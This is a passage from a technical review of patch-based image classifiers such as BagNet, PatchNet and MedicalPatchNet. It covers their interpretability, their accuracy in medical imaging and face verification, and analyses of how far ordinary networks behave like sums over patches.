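Uijlings and colleagues divided each word's contribution equally among its occurrences and plotted each share where the word occurred in the image. For the class "boat", the water, the sky and especially the horizon contributed positively overall. The hulls contributed so negatively that the total over the boat itself was negative.

This map adds up exactly to the classifier's score, apart from the constant, but its entries do not have independent effects. Suppose a word occurs twice in the only stored image, which has weight 1. If the word also occurs twice in the new image, it contributes 2 to the score, or 1 per occurrence. If it occurs four times, it still contributes 2, or ½ per occurrence, and deleting one of the four does not change the score. An occurrence's share therefore depends on how many similar patches there are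 elsewhere in the image, which cannot happen in BagNet.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to a wide range of bag-of-words models. The procedure divides the score first among the visual words, then among the local features that match each word, and finally among the pixels under each feature. The parts add up exactly to the score if the comparison between images is a sum over words, as in the formula above. For other smooth comparisons, the procedure uses a linear approximation around a point where the classifier's score is zero, so the parts add up only approximately.

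The last step divides a feature's score equally among the pixels it covers, so a score of 0.64 for an 8 × 8 feature gives each pixel 0.01. Bach and colleagues adopt this convention because they assume nothing further about the structure of a feature. Detail finer than one feature comes only from the overlap between neighbouring features.

### PatchNet and the averaging of probabilities

*PatchNet* (Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues, 2017) also averages over patches, but it averages probabilities instead of logits. To distinguish two classes, a small convolutional network computes one number for each patch, and a sigmoid function turns that number into a probability. The image's probability is the average over its *N* patches, so it is an exact sum of patch contributions, each at most 1/*N*.

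Applying the sigmoid before averaging rather than after can change the result a great deal. Suppose two patches have logits of 10 and −2. Their average is 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. If the sigmoid comes first, the probabilities are nearly 1 and 0.12, and their average is 0.56. Averaging probabilities therefore prevents one extreme patch from deciding the outcome, as it can when a network averages logits. But it also means that a small but unmistakable sign of disease has little weight in PatchNet. If only 30% of the patches show a lesion and the others score close to 0, the image's probability cannot rise much above 0.3.

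Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that a patch as large as the image would let their method imitate any classifier, while smaller patches locate the evidence more precisely but may cause more errors. They trained a version with 21-pixel patches to tell melanomas from benign skin lesions in images of 192 × 256 pixels. Its test accuracy was 75.3%, against 74.2% for VGG-11 and 60.4% for a network built for class activation mapping, the heatmap method of Zhou and colleagues. These accuracies are not very informative, because 483 of the 600 test images were benign and labelling every image benign would have scored 80.5%.

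The heatmaps are better evidence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared them with areas that experts had marked as typical of melanoma, using a measure on which random maps score 0.5 and perfect maps score 1. PatchNet scored 0.788, compared with 0.667 for class activation mapping and 0.725 for its gradient-based successor, Grad-CAM.

### How many patch scores one region can change

A small receptive field also limits how many positions any one part of the image can affect. Xiang and colleagues needed this number to defend classifiers against adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to cause a wrong answer. Let the sticker be *p* pixels wide, the receptive field *r* pixels wide, and neighbouring receptive fields *s* pixels apart. A receptive field overlaps the sticker if its left edge is in one of *p* + *r* − 1 places, and at most

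$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

of the left edges can fall there. The same holds vertically, so the square of this number limits how many position scores the sticker can change. For a sticker of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, the limits are as follows.

| | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) | Positions | Scores the sticker can change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
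| BagNet-9 | 9 | 8 | 27 × 27 | 5 × 5 | 3% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 8 | 26 × 26 | 6 × 6 | 5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 8 | 24 × 24 | 8 × 8 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | 100% |

When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with stickers covering 3% of the image, it misclassified 99.9% of the ImageNet test images. Yet the share of individual positions with a wrong prediction rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%. A sticker can affect every position, but it has little influence on those whose receptive fields are centred far from it, as one would expect from the effective receptive field.

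A small receptive field limits how many patch scores a sticker can change, but not how large those scores can become. With plain averaging, a few very large scores can still outweigh all the others, and Xiang and colleagues found that successful stickers do produce unusually large scores. Their defence sets negative scores to zero and then, for each class, removes the window with the highest total. The window is just large enough to contain every score that a sticker could change. The removed window's total is at least as high as that of the sticker's window, so the sticker cannot raise a wrong class's remaining total above what that class scores outside the sticker's window.

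With BagNet-17 and stickers covering 1% of the image, the defended classifier correctly classified 55.1% of clean ImageNet images. For 32.3% of the images, Xiang and colleagues could prove that no sticker of that size, in any position, would make the answer wrong. However, choosing and removing the highest window is non-linear pooling, so the output is no longer an exact sum over patches. Edits in distant parts of the image can interact by changing which window is removed.

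### What the patch scores leave open

BagNet's patches overlap heavily. In BagNet-33, most pixels belong to 16 or more patches, and by the formula above, erasing one complete patch can change 9 × 9 = 81 patch scores. A patch's score is therefore not the effect of erasing it. Predicting that effect requires recomputing all 81 scores and adding up the changes. The four-patch example avoids this problem only because its patches do not overlap.

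The score of a single patch also needs an explanation. In BagNet-33 it is a non-linear function of 33 × 33 × 3 = 3,267 numbers, computed by a network about as deep as ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge show a photograph of a cleaver that BagNet-33 labels as a Granny Smith apple. The patches with the highest scores for the apple contain the edges of green pieces of cucumber, which Brendel and Bethge describe as apple-like. The network's computation shows that these patches favoured the apple. It is a plausible interpretation that they did so because they look like the edge of an apple, but the score could also depend on the colour alone.

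Finally, the sum has no term for how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, five separate wheels would be stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Suppose the patches on each wheel add up to 40 for the class "bicycle", those on the frame to 30, those on the saddle to 10, and those on the background to 0. The real bicycle then scores 80 + 30 + 10 = 120, while the five loose wheels score 200. In both images, the patch scores completely and correctly describe how the network combined its evidence, but a person would have to look at the second image to notice that it contains no bicycle.

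## Patch-based classifiers in medical imaging and face recognition

On ImageNet, restricting a network to 33-pixel patches lowered top-five accuracy by about five percentage points. Doctors might accept such a loss to know which parts of a scan produced a diagnosis. In several medical tasks the loss is smaller, because the signs of disease are small.

### Chest X-rays

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cuts chest X-rays of 512 × 512 pixels into 64 separate squares of 64 × 64 pixels. An ordinary EfficientNetV2-S network gives each square a logit for each of 14 labels, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs. MedicalPatchNet averages the 64 logits for each label and then applies a sigmoid to the average, whereas PatchNet averages probabilities.

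BagNet's units are local because its kernels are small, whereas MedicalPatchNet's are local because it cuts the image into squares and processes each one separately. Its EfficientNetV2-S network contains squeeze-and-excitation layers, which would normally make every position depend on the whole image, but here they average over only one square. The squares don't overlap, so each has an independent effect on the logit.

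Wienholt and colleagues trained this model on 223,414 X-rays and compared it with the same network applied to whole images. Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At each score threshold, the curve plots the share of images with a finding that the classifier detects against the share of images without it that are wrongly flagged. The area equals the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if the classifier gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two images with a fracture, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three images without one, the image with the fracture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83.

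On 668 test images, the mean AUROC for the ten findings that radiologists had outlined was 0.907 with patches and 0.908 with whole images. Over all 14 labels, the means were 0.902 and 0.911. Pneumonia was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.815 for 64-pixel patches and 0.906 for 256-pixel patches. This may mean that recognising pneumonia requires a wider view, but only about 14 of the test images show it. With ConvNeXt in place of EfficientNetV2-S, the gap between patches and whole images over all 14 labels was 0.001, so a large loss on pneumonia is unlikely with that network.

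The same method did worse on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs that often contain several objects. After 30 rounds of training, the AUROC was 0.959 with patches and 0.974 without. Wienholt and colleagues describe this gap as slightly larger than the one for X-rays, but the patch model's average sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) was only 64%, compared with 81% for the whole-image model.

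### Retinas and tissue slides

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina, and its first signs are tiny bulges and bleeds. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet with 33-pixel patches to detect it in photographs of 512 × 512 pixels. Each photograph has about 3,600 overlapping patches, so a single bleed contributes to only a small part of the average. They therefore added a penalty on the patch scores to the usual classification loss:

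$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_{c,i,j} |A_{cij}|,$$

where *A<sub>cij</sub>* is the score for class *c* at position (*i*, *j*) and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the scores of uninformative patches towards zero, so fewer patches determine the outcome. The class score is still an exact average of the patch scores.

This sparse BagNet had an AUROC of 0.904 on 6,956 test images, against 0.935 for ResNet-50. It missed 29% of the diseased cases and ResNet-50 missed 24%, though Djoumessi and colleagues describe the two models as comparable. ResNet-50 had the higher AUROC on six of ten datasets from other sources, and the BagNet on the other four. *This actually looks like that* (2024) also reports that a model using 33-pixel patches detected fatty deposits in cross-sectional scans of the retina with accuracy comparable to ResNet-50's.

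Much smaller patches can be enough for tissue samples. In *Deep Learning Under the Microscope* (2019), Paschali, Naeem and colleagues used a BagNet with 9-pixel regions to find cancer in microscope images. They cut each large image into crops and trained the network both on single crops and on the averaged features of groups of crops that share a label. On 500-pixel crops of lymph node tissue, it reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for a ResNet-50 trained the same way and 82.6% for an ordinary BagNet. They trained each of these models only once, so the differences may be partly chance. On images of colon tissue, the figures for groups of crops were 98% and 93%, but that dataset has only 100 images.

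### Faces

Face verification asks whether two photographs show the same person. A standard network turns each photograph into a vector and compares the vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, instead compute a vector *f<sub>i</sub>* for each patch and average these to represent the face. For faces *A* and *B*, the similarity is then

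$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A\cdot f_j^B}{\big\|\sum_i f_i^A\big\|\,\big\|\sum_j f_j^B\big\|}.$$

Each face is 112 pixels wide and has 33 patches of 28 × 28 pixels, so the numerator of the similarity has 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms, one for each pair of patches, such as the left eye in one photograph and the nose in the other. A heatmap on one face has to add up the 33 terms for each patch. The similarity is an exact sum for a given pair of photographs, but as in the normalised classifiers of Li and colleagues, the terms don't have independent effects, because the denominator depends on every patch.

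Accuracy averaged over seven test sets was 95.1% with 28-pixel patches and 95.5% with five 56-pixel patches, compared with 95.1% for the same type of network on whole faces. An earlier version, which compared only patches at the same position, reached 93.1% with 28-pixel patches. It did particularly badly on pairs with one face in profile, where only about 20% of patches had their best match at the same position in the other photograph.

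Ozturk and colleagues also trained BagNets for this task. BagNet-33 reached only 92.8%, although its patches are larger than those in the 28-pixel version of their own network. Their network applies a nearly standard ResNet to each patch, so this result supports the idea that BagNet loses some accuracy because of its extra 1 × 1 convolutions and not only because of its small patches. The 28-pixel version needs more computation, however, taking 81 hours to train compared with 17 for the whole-face network.

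### Which tasks suffer

The largest losses among these studies were on muscle and breast scans. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, trained BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 to recognise a group of muscle diseases in 1,371 MRI images and to classify breast ultrasound images. The table compares their results with those above.

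| Task | Patch width | Image width | Measure | Patches only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ten findings | 64 | 512 | AUROC | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Everyday photographs | 64 | 512 | AUROC | 0.959 | 0.974 |
| Early diabetic retinopathy | 33 | 512 | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| Cancer in lymph node tissue | 9 | 500 | Accuracy | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| Face verification | 28 | 112 | Accuracy | 95.1% | 95.1% |
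| Muscle disease in MRI | 33 | 224 | Accuracy | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Breast ultrasound | 33 | 224 | Accuracy | 66.0% | 81.8% |

The losses seem to depend more on whether a patch can be recognised as evidence without its surroundings than on its relative size. Relative size doesn't explain them, since a patch covers 15% of the image's width in the muscle scans but only 2% in the lymph node images. A bleed in the retina can be recognised wherever it occurs. In one of the two types of muscle scan, however, diseased muscle, blood vessels and fluid in the joints are all bright, and telling them apart may require seeing the surrounding anatomy. Small datasets may also account for part of the loss, since the muscle and breast results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points for BagNet-33.

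Patch-based classifiers have more difficulty with combinations of signs that are far apart in an image. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of congestion in the lungs, which often involves both an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs. An average of patch scores can count each sign as evidence but cannot require both, so strong evidence of one can produce a high score even when the other is absent.

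A task that doctors solve by comparing distant parts of an image may also have local clues. Wienholt and colleagues cite an enlarged heart as a finding that depends on the whole chest, yet they report that their patch model matched the whole-image model on everything except pneumonia. A patch at the heart's edge may contain enough information, or the model may rely on another feature that tends to accompany an enlarged heart in this dataset.

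Some researchers restore context by mixing information between positions, but each score then no longer corresponds exactly to one patch. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a transformer to a BagNet to grade retinal disease. *SAP-ViT* (2026) splits each logit of a vision transformer into one term per patch. The terms add up to the logit, but they can be traced back to the image only approximately, because the vector behind each term already contains information from other patches.

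### Patch scores and expert outlines

Researchers often test a heatmap by checking whether it matches the areas that experts mark. Wienholt and colleagues measured the hit rate, which is how often the brightest point of the map lies inside a radiologist's outline. MedicalPatchNet's map of patch logits had a mean hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the whole-image network and 0.814 for a radiologist. Hit rates were lower for small findings. For fluid around the lungs, the rate was 0.79 when the outlined area was larger than the median and 0.35 otherwise.

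They also measured overlap, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area covered by either. Where the finding was present and the map marked something, mean overlap was 0.227 for Grad-CAM and 0.164 for MedicalPatchNet. When they included false alarms and missed findings, which both count as zero, MedicalPatchNet was slightly ahead, at 0.056 to 0.052. A second version, which multiplies each patch logit by the image's predicted probability, scored 0.069, probably because its maps stay nearly blank when that probability is low.

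In a single pass, this multiplication affects all patches equally, so it cannot move the brightest point. Yet the hit rates for medical devices were 0.668 without it and 0.409 with it. Wienholt and colleagues smooth their maps by averaging over shifted copies of the image, each with its own predicted probability, which could explain part of the difference. Such results depend on both the patch scores and the processing of the map.

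A map that doesn't match an outline can still correctly show what a classifier used. For one X-ray that the models wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, MedicalPatchNet's map followed the course of a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with these tubes, so a tube is a useful clue in the training data but not a sign of the condition. Wienholt and colleagues also imagine a classifier that detects fractures only from an "R" printed on the film. A faithful map would highlight the letter and never hit a fracture, so it would score worse than a map that highlights random bones and sometimes hits one.

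Clues that affect the whole image are harder to detect this way. If one manufacturer's scanner produces a characteristic contrast and is used mainly for sicker patients, every patch contains the clue, so the map is roughly uniform.

For retinopathy, Djoumessi and colleagues drew boxes around a BagNet's highest-scoring patches and checked them against lesions marked by three ophthalmologists on 65 images. About 95% of the boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66% for boxes from guided backpropagation, a gradient-based heatmap method, on ResNet-50. The BagNet's figure was 78% for mild disease. Two clinicians also reviewed 30 images that the BagNet had confidently but wrongly labelled as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, but too few or too slight for a diagnosis, so the error arose in turning sensible patch scores into a decision.

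Ozturk and colleagues tested their face maps against the model rather than against experts. They removed the most highlighted areas first and measured how quickly the similarity fell. Their maps did better than those of xFace, a method that covers parts of a face thousands of times, and took 0.3 seconds instead of 61. But the two methods were used to explain different networks, and a similarity built from patch terms should fall quickly when the patches with the largest terms are removed.

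### What readers did with the evidence

Djoumessi and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors, to judge retinal photographs under three conditions. Each condition used 60 photographs, split equally among healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them.

| Help given | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, healthy | Accuracy, mild disease | Seconds per image |
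|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 15.2 |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 84.2% | 61.7% | 15.9 |
| Prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes | 78.6% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 11.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, which brought the readers to about the accuracy of the model alone. The boxes made them about a quarter faster. Boxes may also have helped with mild disease, but the 12-point difference from the prediction alone was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). No condition used boxes from an ordinary heatmap, so the study does not show whether the readers benefited from exact patch scores or would have done as well with any plausible boxes.

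Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant change in readers' accuracy on the images the model got wrong. The comparison used 15 images and six readers per condition, so it could easily miss a moderate harm. Readers with boxes were faster on these images than readers with the prediction alone, which suggests the boxes did not prompt them to look longer when the model was mistaken.

Seven radiologists who judged the maps for muscle disease were much less positive. Five said they distrusted the model and two tended to distrust it. They complained of highlights outside the muscles, and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues had combined BagNet-33 with ResNet-50 through an attention gate, which multiplies the features at each BagNet position by a factor that also depends on what ResNet-50 computes from the whole image. The maps therefore did not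 show exact patch scores. The combination raised accuracy to 94.8%, slightly above ResNet-50 alone.

The radiologists' distrust of the maps was probably justified. On the five scans with reference outlines, on average only 30% of the highlighting fell inside the outlined areas. Across the dataset, blurring the most highlighted areas first lowered the model's confidence barely more than blurring the least highlighted areas first. The average difference was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

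## How nearly ordinary classifiers behave like a sum over patches

Most image classifiers do not restrict their units to small patches. Any pixel can change any of ResNet-50's 49 position scores, so its logit is not exactly a sum of patch scores, though it may be close. The error depends on how much the position scores change when everything outside their patches is removed.

### A bound from blanking

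The following bound is a simple original argument, not a published result. Choose a window around each position *p*, and let *x*<sup>(*p*)</sup> be the image with grey in place of every pixel outside that window. Suppose this replacement changes the class score *s<sub>p</sub>* at each position by at most *ε*. Each term of the patch sum

$$\hat S(x) = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_p s_p\big(x^{(p)}\big)$$

depends on one window only. The logit *S*(*x*) differs from this sum by the average of *N* differences, none larger than *ε*, so the logit is within *ε* of the patch sum.

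Now make *k* edits *δ<sub>i</sub>* to the image, far enough apart that no window contains pixels from two of them. For an exact patch sum, the joint effect of such edits equals the sum of their separate effects. The logit departs from this rule by

$$D = \Big[S(x) - S\big(x+\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i\big)\Big] - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[S(x) - S(x+\delta_i)\Big].$$

Replacing *S* with *Ŝ* throughout makes *D* zero. The logit of the original image appears in *D* with coefficient 1 − *k*, and the logits of the *k* + 1 edited images each appear once. If the assumption about *ε* holds for all these images, the replacement changes *D* by at most (*k* − 1)*ε* + (*k* + 1)*ε*, so |*D*| ≤ 2*kε*.

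With *ε* = 0.1, the combined effect of three edits differs from the sum of their separate effects by at most 0.6. That hardly matters if the winning class leads by 5, but it could matter if the lead is 0.5. For 50 edits the bound is 10, so it is of little use when someone masks much of the image in small pieces.

A narrow effective receptive field (ERF) does not show that *ε* is small, because the ERF is computed from gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, and blanking is a large change. Measuring *ε* requires running the network on blanked images. These are unlike anything in its training data, so part of the change in output may be a reaction to the grey surroundings.

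A large *ε* doesn't rule out additivity either. If every position's score were the average brightness of the whole image, blanking would greatly change each score, but the logit would still be an exact sum over pixels. Measuring *D* directly avoids this problem.

### Interactions between image parts

*D* measures the interaction between the edited parts, and its sign depends on how they work together. Three functions of two inputs illustrate this. In each, both inputs start at 1, and removing an input sets it to 0.

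| Function | Fall without *x*<sub>1</sub> | Fall without *x*<sub>2</sub> | Fall without both | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*D* is negative if the output requires both parts, and positive if either part can replace the other. These two kinds of interaction can cancel when there are many edits, so a *D* near zero is weaker evidence of additivity for twenty edits than for two.

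Products are particularly hard to describe with one number per feature. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the failure by the total deletion error. For every set *T* of features, they compare the fall in the output after removing *T* with the sum of the attributions *α<sub>i</sub>* in *T*, and add up the differences:

$$\sum_{T}\Big|\,f(x) - f(x_{\text{without }T}) - \sum_{i\in T}\alpha_i\,\Big|.$$

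For the function *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> at (1, 1), removing either input or both lowers the output by 1. The total error of attributions *α*<sub>1</sub> and *α*<sub>2</sub> is |1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>| + |1 − *α*<sub>2</sub>| + |1 − *α*<sub>1</sub> − *α*<sub>2</sub>|. This is at least (1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *α*<sub>2</sub>) − (1 − *α*<sub>1</sub> − *α*<sub>2</sub>) = 1, whatever the attributions are. Attributions of ½ and ½ reach this minimum, with an error of ½ for each single removal. Attributions of 1 and 1 also reach it, with an error of 1 for the joint removal.

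You and colleagues express the lower bound for a product of *d* such features as a linear program. They solved it for *d* from 2 to 20, fitted an exponential curve to the results and stated exponential growth as a conjecture. For this function, one can also calculate the minimum exactly. Averaging a best list of attributions over all reorderings of the features cannot increase the error, so some best list gives every feature the same number. Choosing that number optimally leaves a total error of

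$$\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor} - 1,$$

which agrees with their fitted curve to within 1% at *d* = 20.

| Features | Sets to remove | Smallest total error | Average error per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

The total error grows exponentially only because the number of sets does, and the average error per set falls. But the errors are spread unevenly across the sets. With 20 features, a best list gives each feature 0.1, even though removing any one of them lowers the output by 1. The list is accurate for the many sets of about ten features but badly wrong for single features, which are what people usually ask about.

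If the test adds features to an empty input instead of removing them, attributions of zero for a single product are wrong only for the full set. For a sum of two overlapping products, however, the lower bound on the total error grows with the number of features, by about 22% per feature according to the curve that You and colleagues fitted.

Giving one number to a whole group of features removes the error. For the product, one group with an attribution of 1 is enough if removing any member counts as removing the whole group. You et al. prove that a polynomial needs at most one group for each distinct set of features in its terms. In a patch sum, each patch is such a group. Products of pixels within one patch therefore cause no error, but no group covers a product of features in distant parts of the image.

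They also built a network that selects up to 20 groups of patches for each image, each group containing 20% of the image's patches. It runs a pretrained vision transformer on each group and adds up the weighted results. Its error rate on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, was 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for a BagNet and 9.7% for the transformer on whole images. But the groups and their weights depend on the whole image, so changing pixels outside a group can change that group's contribution.

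### Masking photographs

These lower bounds matter for an image classifier only if it combines evidence from distant places in a product-like way. Brendel and Bethge tested this on standard ImageNet networks. They divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which masks about a quarter of the image. They compared how much the logit changed when they masked all these squares at once with the sum of the changes when they masked each one alone. These two numbers are equal for a BagNet with small enough patches. For other networks, they used the correlation between the two numbers as a measure of interaction.

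VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart, although its receptive field is 212 pixels wide. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. A sum over patches therefore approximates VGG-16 better than it does the ResNets and DenseNets that outperform it.

The measure can overstate additivity in two ways. If the joint effect were always half the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would be perfect even though the sum was wrong by a factor of two. The test also masks fewer squares when the squares are larger. With squares 112 pixels wide, it would mask only one, and the joint effect would equal the sum by definition. Some of the rise in correlation with square size therefore comes from the design of the test.

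Brendel and Bethge also correlated the logits of VGG-16 with those of their own networks. The correlation was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. They call this only a first hint, since different computations can produce similar outputs. Any two accurate classifiers will tend to give high scores to the same classes. BagNet-33's accuracy on individual ImageNet classes also resembled that of ordinary networks, but the same caution applies.

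A sum over patches also stays the same when the patches are moved around, and scrambling an image tests for this property. Cutting up an image creates new edges, so Brendel and Bethge instead used texture synthesis, which builds a new image where the network's features occur together about as often as in the original, but in different places. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% on the texturised ones, many of which are hard for a person to recognise in the printed examples. However, the test favours VGG-16 because the procedure preserves the statistics of that kind of network's own features. Texture synthesis does not work well for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons that are not fully understood, so there is no corresponding result for the networks with stronger interactions.

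In another test, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, or about 13% of the image. The table gives the average probability left for the class that was most probable before masking. Lower numbers mean the heatmap better identified the areas the network depends on. DeepLIFT is an attribution method that passes differences from a reference input back through the layers.

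| Network tested | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.326 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.371 |

BagNet-17's maps located more damaging areas in all four networks than integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did, even though those two methods had access to the tested network and BagNet-17's maps came from a different one. BagNet-17 therefore sums evidence from places that matter to ordinary classifiers.

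This doesn't mean that ordinary classifiers sum evidence over patches. A network that requires both a beak and a comb to recognise a hen would also fail if the beak were masked. Brendel and Bethge attribute the deeper networks' greater robustness to their use of larger spatial relationships. But a plain sum would also be robust if enough evidence remained outside the masked squares, so the joint masking test is better evidence for Brendel and Bethge's explanation.

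### Shuffling features

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested directly whether networks can use the arrangement of features. They trained residual networks with theoretical receptive fields (which they call "effective") 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels wide. They used three datasets, which were ImageNet, Sketchy (75,471 line drawings in 125 classes, with almost no texture) and a set of 37,322 colour photographs of 50 kinds of animals.

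Accuracy rose with the width of the receptive field, much more for the drawings than for the animals. Wider fields required larger kernels and so more weights. To check whether the weights explained the gain, Farahat and colleagues added channels to networks with small fields until they had as many weights as the 227-pixel network. Accuracy improved only slightly, which suggests that these networks are less accurate mainly because of their small fields rather than their fewer weights.

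A wider receptive field might help only by producing better local features, which the network then adds up regardless of position. To separate this effect from any use of the features' spatial arrangement, Farahat and colleagues froze each trained network and attached a second network to its last feature map. The second network used 3 × 3 convolutions and could combine features from the whole image. They trained it in three ways.

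| Second network | Sketchy | Animals and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 convolutions, features in place | Large gain for small receptive fields | Small gain |
| 1 × 1 convolutions, features in place | Slight gain | Slight gain |
| 3 × 3 convolutions, features shuffled | Smaller gain, for the 11- and 23-pixel networks | No further gain |

The shuffled version moved the features in the same way for every image, which lost no information but separated features that belonged next to each other. It did not match the unshuffled version on ImageNet or on the drawings, so the gain on both came largely from the arrangement of the features, though the gain on ImageNet was small.

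They also trained the second network on unshuffled features and then shuffled the features at random. For each class, they calculated a scrambling ratio, which is the F1 score after shuffling divided by the score before. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network identifies correctly with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. With 11-pixel features, the ratio ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across the animal classes and from 0.05 to 0.91 across the ImageNet classes. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the least affected ImageNet classes, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most affected.

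A low ratio doesn't prove that recognising a class requires ordered features, because the second network was never trained on shuffled features. But that alone would not explain such large differences between classes. Moving features only between neighbouring positions also did much less harm than moving them across the whole image. A list of patch contributions may therefore describe nearly all of the computation for zebras, but could omit an essential part of it for a horse cart.

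The networks' use of arrangement has limits. Even for the drawings, receptive fields wider than 47 pixels added little, and a 47-pixel square covers only about 4% of the image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that the networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and found no evidence that the networks represent the global shape of objects. If so, most interactions should occur within moderately large patches, which is consistent with the weak long-range interactions in VGG-16.

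They also searched for the smallest crop of each image that a network still classified correctly. From the whole image, they took a crop at each corner with three quarters of the height and width, enlarged it to full size, and repeated the process on the crops that the network classified correctly. The 227-pixel network recognised smaller crops than the 11-pixel one. For a zebra, the face or some stripes were enough. A network with a large receptive field may therefore need only a small part of the image. However, the enlargement explains part of the difference, because when a crop half as wide as the image is enlarged to full size, an 11-pixel unit covers only 5.5 pixels of the original.

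### Standard networks trained on patches

MedicalPatchNet runs an ordinary network on separate squares of an X-ray, so its output is an exact sum over patches. A similar approach works on ImageNet. In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on random square crops of ImageNet images, giving each crop the label of its image. To classify a new image, they averaged the logits of its crops. The table compares how often the highest-scoring class was correct.

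| Patch width (pixels) | Share of the image's area | Top-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8% | 66.5% |
| 96 | 18% | 72.4% |
| 128 | 33% | 74.7% |
| 224 (whole image) | 100% | 78.4% |

With 96-pixel patches, the error rate is 27.6%, compared with 21.6% for the whole-image network, so about 28% more images are misclassified. The whole-image network reached its accuracy in 88 passes through the data, while the 96-pixel version was at 70.8% after 100 passes and needed 1,280 to reach 72.4%.

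On smaller datasets, patches sometimes beat whole images. On STL-10, which has only 500 labelled training images per class, a ResNet-18 reached 83.0% with 48-pixel patches and 70.3% with the full 96 pixels. However, Madala and colleagues trained the whole-image version without the usual measures against overfitting, such as random cropping. The result is therefore stronger evidence that cropping helps than that patches are sufficient.

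They go further and claim that ordinary networks, trained on whole images, also work by classifying patches. As evidence, they ran a standard pretrained ResNet-50 on single 32-pixel patches and plotted the logits. The resulting heatmaps looked much like those of a network trained on 96-pixel patches, even for some images that the two networks classified differently. But they show only selected examples and give no measure of similarity. The test also used only isolated patches. Showing that the pretrained network's output for a whole image is close to the average of its patch scores would require comparing the two, much as in the definition of *ε*.

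### Texture bias and its re-test

In 2018, many researchers assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues challenged this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, and had both networks and people classify them into 16 categories.

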